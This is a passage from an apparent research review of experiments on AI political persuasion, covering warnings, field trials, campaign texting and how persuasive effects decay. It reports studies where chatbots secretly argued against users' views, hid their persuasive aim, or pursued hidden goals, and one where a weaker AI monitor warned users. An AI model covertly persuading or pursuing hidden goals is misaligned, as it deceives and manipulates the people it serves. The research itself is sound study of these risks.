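Researchers can also keep the persuader and the conversation the same and change the receiver. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) did this with a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle.

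Across both experiments, people who had seen the warning changed their views 48% less than people who hadn't (95% interval 37% to 60%). The reduction was 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

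The 48% is a share of the total change from before the chat to after it. Neither experiment had a group with a neutral conversation, so that change includes any drift towards the middle. If unwarned people move by 8 points, 2 of which are drift, and warned people move by 4, the warning has removed 4 of the 6 points of real persuasion, which is two thirds rather than half. A demand effect could bias the result the other way, since people warned about manipulation may guess that the researchers want to see resistance.

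Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a reduction of similar size among 1,500 British adults. Their chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points without any label and by 13.1 points with a prominent notice that it was an AI, which nearly everyone had realised anyway. The shift was only 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim. People who saw these instructions wrote slightly more messages and spent longer in the chat than those who saw no label. A shorter conversation therefore can't explain the smaller effect, which makes this unusually clear evidence that something in the receiver had changed.

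Warnings don't always work so well. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, telling shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelling those products, barely reduced its success. Perhaps the shoppers had no prior opinion to defend, or were used to sponsored recommendations.

A longer lesson may help too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), people played a game as a language model going through its training, while a comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. An AI then asked people in both groups for money or recommended a hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among those who had played the game. If half the comparison group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. The study had only 274 participants, so the true reduction in odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

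Researchers can also give receivers help instead of teaching them to resist. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions, such as which candidate to hire, while talking to an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. Half the participants also had a second, weaker AI that read the conversation and sent them private warnings. When the first AI had a hidden goal, it achieved that goal 65.4% of the time with people on their own and 30.4% of the time with people who had the second AI.

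Those figures are success rates, not persuasive effects, because nobody made the same decisions without an AI. The adviser also raised false alarms, and people with an adviser followed honest recommendations 8.6 percentage points less often. Still, the result complicates any claim about a fixed ceiling, because a person with an adviser is a different kind of receiver, and the adviser can improve along with the persuader.

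None of these experiments shows that receivers have a ceiling, or that a warning lowers it. Suppose a weak model moves people by 6 pp and a strong one by 12 pp. A warning might make people discount everything they read by half, reducing the effects to 3 and 6 pp. Or it might make them refuse to move by more than 6 pp, so both models would have an effect of 6 pp. An experiment with only the strong model would find a drop from 12 to 6 pp in either case, but a still stronger model could get back to 12 pp only in the first.

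### An experiment that crosses all three

Researchers can tell such cases apart by varying the persuader, the channel and the receiver in the same experiment, so that every combination occurs. Suppose the two newest models each shift support for the car charge by 10 pp in 15-minute text chats, and an older model shifts it by 6 pp. Researchers would randomly assign residents to one of these three models and to a chat of 15 or 45 minutes. They could also hold some of the chats by voice instead of text.

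A third random assignment would determine whether residents get a warning, an AI adviser or neither. Prior knowledge is harder to vary. Residents who know a lot about traffic policy probably differ from others in age, education and how much they drive. Researchers could instead give a random half of the residents a neutral briefing the day before to measure the effect of knowledge itself.

Each type of receiver needs its own control group for each length of chat, since a warning about manipulation or a 45-minute chat about cooking might change ratings without any persuasion. Asking participants beforehand how they feel about AI would also help. When Costello and colleagues looked for traits that predicted persuasion, they found that people who trusted AI were persuaded more and frequent users of AI were persuaded less, while politics, age and religion made no reliable difference.

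Each possible cause of the plateau would produce a different pattern. In the table, "better preparation" means more training and better instructions for the two newest models.

| Cause of the plateau | 45 minutes instead of 15 | Better preparation | Different receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver ceiling | No gain | No gain | The newest models level off together at a new height; the older model changes little if it is still below that height |
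| Channel limit | Both newest models gain, the more capable one more | Little gain unless they learn to say more in fewer words | Effects may change for all three models |
| Newest models equally persuasive | Both gain equally, or neither does | At least one gains | The newest models stay level with each other |
| Too few good arguments | No gain | No gain unless they invent evidence | People new to the topic move further than people who have heard the arguments |
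| Scale bound | No recorded gain | No recorded gain | People who start lower on the scale move further |

A receiver ceiling, a shortage of arguments and a scale bound would each prevent any gain from more time or better preparation. Researchers can check for a scale bound by adding harder questions, and for a shortage of arguments by repeating the experiment on a topic with more arguments on each side. If the newest models stay level through all these changes, a receiver ceiling becomes the best remaining explanation.

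The older model matters because its effect is below the plateau. Suppose a warning cuts the newest models' effect from 10 to 7 percentage points. If the older model's effect stays at 6 points, the warning seems to have lowered the receivers' ceiling. If the older model's effect falls to about 4 points, receivers are probably just discounting everything they hear.

If better training doesn't make a model more persuasive, that is convincing evidence of a limit in the receivers only if the training worked. Researchers could first show that the same training makes the model more persuasive on another topic, or with receivers who are easier to persuade. Longer chats have a similar problem, because bored people stop reading. Hidden questions about what the chatbot said in the last ten minutes would show whether people took in the extra arguments.

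### Why this takes so many people

Most of these predictions are about interactions, meaning that the effect of one change depends on another. If the channel is the limit, for instance, the gap between two models should be larger in long chats than in short ones. Suppose the gap is 2 pp in 15-minute chats and 6 pp in 45-minute chats. The main effect of the model is the average gap, 4 pp, and the interaction is the difference between the gaps, also 4 pp.

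Although the two numbers are the same size, the interaction is much harder to detect. With N people split equally among the four combinations, each combination has N/4 people. If ratings have a standard deviation σ, each combination's average has a variance of 4σ²/N. The main effect is the mean of two averages minus the mean of the other two, so its variance is also 4σ²/N. The interaction adds and subtracts all four averages without halving any of them, so its variance is 16σ²/N. Its standard error is therefore twice as large, and halving it to match the main effect's takes four times as many people.

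If the residual standard deviation is 20 points, a study needs about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 4 pp, about 3,140 for an interaction of 4 pp, and about 12,500 for an interaction of 2 pp. It also needs about 12,500 to detect a 4 pp difference between warned and unwarned people in the interaction between model and chat length.

In the donation contest, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the AI's lead over canvassers to within 3.4 percentage points, using 2,547 people across those two groups. If they had split the same people between short and long conversations to see whether the lead changed, they would have measured that change only to within 6.8 points. Measuring it to within 3.4 points would have taken about 10,200 people and many more hours from canvassers at £140 each.

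Researchers can reduce the cost by making the conditions more extreme. If comparing 5-minute and 45-minute chats doubles the interaction effect, the experiment needs only a quarter as many people. They can also run the experiment in stages, starting with the two newest models and two lengths of chat. If longer chats open a clear gap between the models, the 15-minute plateau was not a receiver ceiling, and researchers will have shown this without paying for the warnings and advisers.

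## Field trials in ordinary use

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers paid people to sit through a conversation with a persuader. Outside a study, people delete the message, skip the paragraph or never raise the subject. A field trial is a randomised experiment that takes place in people's ordinary lives and leaves them free to do all this. It therefore measures a different quantity:

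total effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

If 4% of residents answer a text about the car charge, and the chat moves them by 10 percentage points, the average effect on everyone who got the text is 0.4 points. We can learn little about a receiver ceiling from an average this small, because even if a future chatbot moved the people who answer by 40 points, the average would be only 1.6 points.

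### From the whole list to the people who replied

A field trial first gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is averaged over everyone who was sent the message, including those who ignored it. Suppose a campaign has phone numbers for 20,000 residents and texts a random 10,000 of them an invitation to chat about the charge. Only 400 accept. A later survey of all 20,000 finds average support of 47.4 among those who got the text and 47.0 among the rest, so the intention-to-treat effect is 0.4 pp.

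Researchers can then work out the effect on the people who chatted. If the text had no effect on the 96% who ignored it, the 4% who chatted account for the whole difference, and they must have moved by 0.4 / 0.04 = 10 percentage points on average. Comparing the 400 directly with everyone else would be a mistake, because people who agree to chat about a traffic charge probably already had different views of it.

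Dividing by such a small share magnifies every error. Suppose the text irritates the people who ignore it and lowers their support by 0.1 pp. The intention-to-treat effect falls to about 0.3 pp, and the estimated effect of the chat falls from 10 pp to 7.6 pp. Sampling error is a bigger problem. If ratings have a residual standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the intention-to-treat effect runs from about −0.15 to 0.95 pp, so the interval for the chat runs from −4 to 24 pp. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 pp, researchers would need about 39,000 survey respondents per group.

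Randomising after people reply requires far fewer texts. The campaign sends everyone the same neutral opening, such as a question about life in the city. When someone answers, the software randomly decides whether the chatbot will argue for the charge or talk about recycling, and researchers compare the two groups. Detecting an effect of 10 percentage points takes about 63 people per group, or around 3,200 texts at a 4% reply rate. Multiplying the measured effect by the reply rate gives the average effect across everyone texted. But the measured effect applies only to people who answer texts from strangers, and those who don't may be easier or harder to persuade.

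### What attention costs

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps: people must receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues applied this division to chatbots and measured both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025).

Two survey experiments with 10,417 people measured acceptance. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. In the second, which covered three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. These similar results were not due to a receiver ceiling, since a newer Claude model moved people further on the same tuition policy in the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which also found that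 newer models outperform campaign ads.

To study reception, the 2025 team bought ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Offering $1 for a conversation lowered the cost of each one. They compared these costs with the cost of showing people an unskippable YouTube ad, assuming that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, roughly what they had measured five weeks after the first experiment.

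| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Meta ad inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid survey website | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of the third column. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of its survey-experiment effect a YouTube ad would keep in the real world. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest answer for the ad and assumed the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer, the ad would have an effect of 0.7 pp and cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Even the cheapest chatbot in the table costs less per persuaded voter than the ad only if ads keep less than about 2% of their effect.

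It is reasonable to reduce the estimated effect of ads more than the chatbot's, because an ad can play with nobody watching, while a person who types a reply has usually read something. But the team noticed that people who came through Meta engaged less than the paid participants, so the chatbot's estimated effect should probably be reduced too. Also, a "persuaded voter" here is someone who came to support a policy, not necessarily someone who changed their vote.

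Chatbots were also hard to scale up. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering payment, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded people, an average effect of 0.04 percentage points. A campaign might do worse, since the ads came from a university, and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations.

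### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

Some US campaigns tried a more direct approach in 2026, texting voters and letting a chatbot carry on the conversation with anyone who answered. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, gave the firm's own figures of over 3 million texts and over 35,000 conversations. About 1.2% of texts led to a conversation. If every conversation had an effect of 10 percentage points, the average effect would be about 0.12 points per text sent, or 12 people for every 10,000 texts.

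The average effect per voter may be higher, because a campaign can text the same person several times. If each voter got three texts, 3.5% of voters had a conversation and the average effect was 0.35 percentage points. Repeated texts might also explain why the published response rates disagree. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying* (2026), Santalucia reported 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1% of texts, but the article also says 5–10% of people respond. The higher figure may also include people who replied only to opt out. Ace Parsi's congressional campaign in West Virginia, which used such a chatbot, told CBS News that about 400 people had a conversation after it sent 23,000 texts, a rate of 1.7%.

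The assumed 10 pp comes from survey experiments and may be too high. Santalucia said that 10–20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. If only those long conversations had the full effect and the rest had none, the average effect would fall to 0.01–0.02 pp per text. But someone who texts a chatbot for an hour without payment may be more attentive than a survey participant.

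Campaigns can't settle this from their own records. Convos, a company that supplies these chatbots, has its system score each voter from 0 to 100 on support for the candidate. A voter's score might rise because of the chatbot's arguments, or because the voter was polite or had liked the candidate all along. A campaign could learn more by leaving a random part of its list alone and comparing it with the rest. The comparison would also capture indirect effects, which matter because Parsi's campaign used the conversations to decide whom its staff and the candidate should phone. But detecting an effect of 0.12 percentage points on a yes-or-no choice takes about 2.7 million people per group, even if all of them reveal how they voted.

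Better models may not raise reply rates much if voters dislike AI outreach that tries to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), an experiment in the US and Britain, asked people to imagine that a campaigner or a chatbot had contacted them about an issue. It reports a penalty for outreach that tries to persuade and another for outreach by AI. What people say about an imagined text is only a rough guide to whether they would answer a real one. David Rand also calls engagement "a high bar to clear" in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

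### An assistant that argues in secret

Users of general-purpose assistants start the conversation themselves, so these assistants have the attention that texting campaigns lack, but so far they seldom take sides. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a research centre at Princeton, reports on 160 ChatGPT users who asked election questions in their own accounts just before the midterms. The chatbot recommended a vote in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When its memory of earlier conversations was on, its answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. A lean in that direction is more likely to reinforce opinions than to change them.

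In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that secretly argued against each user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups had an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

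The secret persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The third group came from the same pool but moved much further when a chatbot had their attention, so 0.034 standard deviations can't be the most that any persuader could achieve with these people.

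The smaller figure is also uncertain. If the groups were equal in size and people's first and last answers had a correlation of 0.8, its standard error would be about 0.026 and its 95% interval would be roughly −0.02 to 0.09. The secret chatbot may have had no effect, or up to a quarter of the effect of the open conversation. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than that of an argument made in the second week.

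A small dose and a resistant receiver would produce the same average effect. The next table shows how large the effect on people who discussed the policy must have been, depending on how many people discussed it.

| Share of users who discussed the policy | Effect on those users (standard deviations) | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 | 189% |
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% |
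| 50% | 0.07 | 19% |
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |

If the policy came up for one user in ten, the chatbot was about as persuasive when it argued secretly as when it argued openly. If it came up for everyone, the secret arguments barely worked. The headline results are consistent with every row of the table, so their interpretation depends on how often the policy came up.

Ordinary use plausibly exposes people to only a small dose of AI persuasion on any one policy. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 84.4% of the active ChatGPT users it studied used AI most often for productivity. It also cites an analysis of 1.1 million conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing made up 77% of use. Few of those conversations would turn to any particular economic policy. In surveys that CITP Blog cites, between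 8% and 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, but asking one question about a candidate is very different from debating a specific policy. By contrast, conversations with a shopping assistant are always about shopping, which helps explain how the chatbots in the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues could steer so many choices.

The dose also depends on how hard the chatbot argues. A secret persuader has to fit its case into an answer that still looks helpful, so it can't send several hundred words of evidence to someone who wanted help with an email. Weak arguments may do nothing even when everybody reads them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for a side with models that simply gave information. It found a clear persuasive effect when models argued for a side. When they only gave information, it found no significant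 effect and could rule out any effect large enough to matter by a threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Resistance alone would have to be unusually strong to explain the gap. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that warning people about ChatGPT's political bias made them push back more and cut persuasion by 28%, which would reduce 0.36 to 0.26. Even the warnings that halved persuasion in other experiments would leave 0.18, and reaching 0.034 would take a cut of about 90%. Rare or weak arguments therefore probably account for much of the difference, though people may also skip political remarks they didn't ask for.

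Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That is fair for this dose and this policy, but the danger also depends on how many people use the assistant. If half the electorate used it and the true effect was 1 pp, the average effect across all voters would be 0.5 pp, several times the texting campaigns' 0.12 pp per text. A company could also have its assistant raise the subject more often.

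### If AI is so persuasive, where are the effects?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive ability AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If the ads had worked, he would have expected a late swing toward the Republicans. He adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

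The election result is weak evidence about what AI can do in conversation. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, many of the ads altered real photographs or showed scenes too absurd to believe. A better image generator doesn't improve an ad's argument. We also don't know how the Republicans would have done without the ads. The ads could have gained them half a point without changing the outcome, and a four-point polling error would hide a gain of that size.

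The effect of conversations would be even harder to detect. If each of Vector Political's 35,000 conversations had an effect of 10 pp, they changed about 3,500 minds across all the races the firm worked on. That number would be the same whether the receivers' ceiling was 12 pp or 40 pp, so the absence of a visible effect is almost no help in distinguishing a low ceiling from a high one.

The foreign operations mostly failed to reach a wider audience. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations never get past this problem. Another academic it interviewed, Chong Ja Ian, warned that some attempts may not have come to light. Operations that persuade people quietly may be harder to notice than those that reply to their own posts.

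Tadepalli's explanation is partly about exposure and partly about receivers. He says that study participants volunteer their attention, and that their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly says that getting attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. The reply rates are good evidence for the claims about attention, but the claims about strongly held views need separate evidence, which the absence of election effects can't supply. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, people who initially disagreed moved further than the average participant, though people can disagree with a policy without caring much about it.

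When field trials find no effect, that is evidence against the claim that AI is already swinging elections through conversation. It also suggests a limit that survey experiments can't detect. People have limited time and choose whom to listen to, so the share who reply may have its own ceiling. Field trials can test whether more capable models can raise that share by writing a better first message or by being useful before they argue.

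### A more informative trial

Suppose researchers offer residents a free AI travel assistant for eight weeks, after telling them that it may take sides on local issues. (Testing persuasion on people without telling them, as one team did on Reddit, would look more natural but raises serious ethical problems.) They randomly assign each resident to an older model, the newest model or a neutral version. They also send a random half a weekly suggestion to ask the assistant about the city's transport plans.

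This is an encouragement design, because it randomises the suggestion to have the conversation and leaves the choice to the resident. Suppose 5% of residents discuss the car charge without the suggestion and 35% do with it. If the suggestion raises average support by 3 pp among users of the newest model, the effect of the conversation is 3 / 0.30 = 10 pp for people who had it only because of the suggestion. If the suggestion affected people merely by making them think about traffic, the views of users of the neutral version would also change, so those users provide a check.

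Encouragement also makes it practical to compare models. If the newest model moves people by 10 pp per conversation and the older one by 6 pp, the 4 pp gap shrinks to 0.2 pp across all users when only 5% of them have a conversation. Detecting that gap would take about 157,000 people per model. Encouragement raises it to 1.4 pp, which takes only about 3,200 people per model to detect. Researchers could also offer some residents £5 to find out whether people who talk only for money are harder to move.

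The software should log every time the charge comes up, in all groups, along with how many claims the assistant made and whether it followed its instructions. If the three versions behave identically until someone first mentions the charge, researchers can compare just the people who mentioned it without undoing the random assignment. They can't do this with later mentions, because a pushy assistant may put people off the subject. Comparing people who discussed the charge once with people who discussed it ten times would also mislead, since the difference would mostly reflect how much each person cares about traffic. To measure the effect of repeated arguments, researchers could randomly assign some users an assistant that argues only the first time the charge comes up and others one that argues every time.

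Outcomes should include behaviour, such as signing a petition or answering the city's public consultation. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a trial that measured only ratings could miss an improvement. Public records of signatures also cover residents who stopped using the assistant or never answered the final survey.

Researchers who can't modify an assistant can randomise whether people use one. Zhao and colleagues asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, so that both groups experienced stopping. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased the time people spent with others. A similar trial could measure whether ordinary use shifts political views. But people who stop using AI may also hear more from friends and neighbours, which could change their views independently of the assistant's arguments.

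For every model, researchers should publish the share of people who engaged and the effect on those who did. Suppose 4% of residents talk to the older model about the charge and 8% talk to the newest, and both models move those people by 6 percentage points. The average effect across all residents doubles, from 0.24 to 0.48 percentage points, even though the newest model is no more persuasive once a conversation has begun.

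## Follow-up studies of decay and repeated exposure

An assistant that people use every week can argue for the car charge many times. The combined effect depends on how much of each conversation's effect remains when the next one starts. Retention is the share of the immediate persuasive effect that remains at a later follow-up. If a conversation moves people by 10 pp and they are still 4 pp above the control group a month later, retention is 40%.

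Lasting change may have a different ceiling from immediate change. Suppose two successive models both have an immediate effect of 10 pp, but people remember the newer model's arguments better, so 30% of the effect remains after six months instead of 15%. The lasting effect has then doubled from 1.5 to 3 pp, even though the immediate effect has levelled off. Conversely, a newer model might have an immediate effect of 15 pp instead of 10, yet both groups could be 1.5 pp above the control group six months later because friends, newspapers and habit pull everyone back to similar views.

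### What remains after weeks and months

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by about a fifth, and the effect was just as large two months later. Changes in opinions on policies and candidates have faded faster.

| Study | Persuader | Delay | Retention |
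|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | AI | 2 months | about 100% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | AI | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | AI | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Video of a teacher | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Lin and colleagues (US) | AI | over a month | 26% to 34% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
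| Hackenburg and colleagues | Human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

These figures don't form a single decay curve, because the topics, models and participants differ. Voters kept hearing from both campaigns after their chat, whereas few people who give up a conspiracy theory then meet someone who argues them back into it. That might explain why the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted, but nobody has tested this explanation.

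In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, inviting back everyone from their comparison of AI with expert humans. On policy issues, 2,782 people answered, typically ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

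The AI still led the humans by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). This small lead suggests that the human persuaders had not reached the limit of lasting change in these receivers, because at that limit a stronger persuader could not have produced more.

About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, people received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. The AI's lead fell from 14.7 to 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at most about a third of it survived. Some people may have felt that they had already done their share, rather than forgotten why they gave.

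Two studies with shorter delays found no fading, but neither was precise enough to rule out substantial fading. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that the effect was the same size 14 days later. Even with 400 participants, the interval is wide enough to include a loss of about half. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that the moral judgements of about 50 people shifted in the direction a chatbot had argued for. On the study's index of persuasion, the difference from a neutral chat was 0.107 at first and 0.128 after two weeks. The interval for the second figure runs from almost zero to about 0.25, so the effect could have doubled or nearly vanished.

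### Two ways to calculate retention

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election study by Lin and colleagues, responds to critics who expected such shifts to be volatile and inconsequential by citing the finding that a third of the effect lasted a month. The strength of that response depends on where the remaining third comes from.

The obvious way to measure retention is to compare the groups again at follow-up. For the US candidates, this gave 26%, but the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Lin and colleagues had preregistered a different method, which estimates how much of each person's change during the conversation remains at follow-up. It gave a retention of 34% (23% to 44%). In their simulations, this method detected persistence 85% of the time, compared with 41% for the group comparison.

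The simulations assumed that people's first ratings contained no random error, but real ratings do. Suppose a chatbot persuades nobody, and each rating is a person's steady opinion plus fresh noise that makes up a tenth of the variance. Someone whose first rating happened to be too low will tend to give higher ratings both after the chat and at follow-up. Even with the researchers' adjustment for first ratings, the method would then show about 47% retention of an effect that never existed. The real bias is probably smaller, because people remember what they answered eight minutes earlier and repeat it. The group comparison avoids the problem altogether.

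Retention, the follow-up effect as a share of the immediate effect, is a noisy measure. The effect on choosing Harris was 3.06 points immediately and 2.97 at follow-up, a retention of 97%. The effect on choosing Trump fell from 2.22 to 0.04, a retention of 2%. This difference is not enough to conclude that arguments for Harris last longer than arguments for Trump. A follow-up has to measure a smaller effect with fewer people, so it needs a much larger sample than the original experiment.

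### Politeness, dropout and repeated questions

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please the researchers. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it has little bearing on the 11 that disappeared, some of which may have reflected politeness rather than a change of opinion. If politeness accounted for 4 of the original 12.9 points, the real effect was 8.9 points and people kept 21% of it instead of 14%.

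The researchers also had reason to expect the AI's effects to fade faster than the humans', because its long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections, and opinions adopted without much thought tend not to last. But the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, which counts against the idea that it persuades people only by overwhelming them.

Dropout biases estimates of retention if the people who come back differ from those who don't. Suppose a conversation moves everyone by 10 pp, after which half of them keep the whole change and half lose it, so true retention is 50%. If 80% of those who kept the change answer the follow-up and only 50% of those who lost it do, the average change among respondents is 6.2 pp, and retention looks like 62%.

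One safeguard against dropout is to assume that everyone missing from the follow-up returned to their original opinion. When Lin and colleagues did this for the 16% who hadn't returned, their estimate fell from 34% to 25%. Chen and colleagues lost more people, with 3,412 of 5,198 answering after five weeks. The same assumption would reduce their 57% to roughly 37%. In the ten-month follow-up, about 69% of participants returned. Return rates did not differ between the AI and human groups, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers accounted for uneven dropout.

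Studies that ask for several conversations lose even more participants. Of the 2,644 people who registered for the four-week Italian study described in *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 814 completed all four weekly conversations and 770 passed the quality checks. Each session required ten exchanges, an opening message of at least 50 words and another 50 words of feedback. People willing to do that four times are probably unusual, and those who found the chatbot irritating had good reason to leave.

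Asking the same question again can also change the answer. Some people remember their last rating and repeat it to seem consistent, which makes persuasion look more durable than it is. A survey after one month may remind people of the chatbot's arguments and so strengthen the effect measured at six months. To keep one follow-up from affecting the next, researchers can randomly assign each person a single follow-up date, so that different people supply the one-month, three-month and six-month results. The estimates are then somewhat less precise than if everyone were surveyed each time.

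### How repeated conversations might add up

Suppose someone has a conversation about the car charge every month. Each conversation adds an effect e, and a share r of the accumulated effect remains a month later. The total is e after the first conversation, e + re after the second and e + re + r²e after the third, and it approaches e / (1 − r) as the conversations continue.

With e = 12.9 pp and half the effect surviving each month, the total approaches 12.9 / 0.5, or about 26 pp. But at that rate, only 0.1% of a conversation's effect would remain after ten months, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found 14%. Matching their result with a constant monthly rate requires r = 0.82, and the total then approaches 72 pp. That rate doesn't fit either, because 82% of the effect would survive the first month, far more than the one-month studies of political opinion found.

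A better fit is a rapid loss followed by a slow one. The next table compares these assumptions, with one conversation a month.

| How the effect of one conversation fades | Left after 1 month | Left after 10 months | Total after 12 conversations (pp) | Eventual total (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half is lost every month | 50% | 0.1% | 26 | 26 |
| 18% is lost every month | 82% | 14% | 65 | 72 |
| 60% is lost in the first month, then 11% a month | 40% | 14% | 47 | 60 |
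| The same for ten months, after which the rest is permanent | 40% | 14% | 47 | No limit |

The last two assumptions fit every follow-up at one and ten months and give the same total after a year, but their forecasts differ after that. If the remaining 14% is permanent, each further year of conversations adds about 22 pp, and the total rises until something else stops it. Only a follow-up much later than ten months could show which assumption is right. Sampling error makes the forecast even less certain. If the monthly loss is constant, the interval around the 1.9 pp result alone allows an eventual total anywhere from 44 to about 100 pp.

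Totals this large can't occur on a 0–100 scale where the control group averages 47. The additive model must therefore fail at some point, and where it fails helps show what kind of limit receivers have. Suppose a receiver will not move more than 15 pp from their original view, however many conversations they have. If 40% of the first conversation's 12.9 pp survives the month, they start the second at 5.2 pp and it can add at most 9.8. If the receiver instead limits how far they will move in any one conversation, the second can add the full 12.9 and the total reaches 18.1 pp. Both receivers move the same amount in the first conversation, so a plateau measured in single conversations can't show whether repeated conversations would move people past it.

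The shortfall from the additive prediction measures saturation, meaning that each extra conversation adds less than the one before. A ceiling in the receiver is one possible cause, but the persuader may also have repeated itself, ratings may have reached the top of the scale, or people may have become bored or wary. Quiz takers, for example, became wary after catching Claude in a false claim. A total above the prediction would suggest that later conversations add more than earlier ones, perhaps because a second conversation revives half-forgotten arguments.

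### What happens over several weeks

The most informative randomised study of repeated chatbot use, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), concerns companionship rather than politics. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final survey a month later.

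Outcomes changed in different ways over time, so a forecast from the first session would have been wrong about most of them. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4. People's views of the AI as a friend or a tool formed within a week and then did not change. Sadness at the end of a conversation rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

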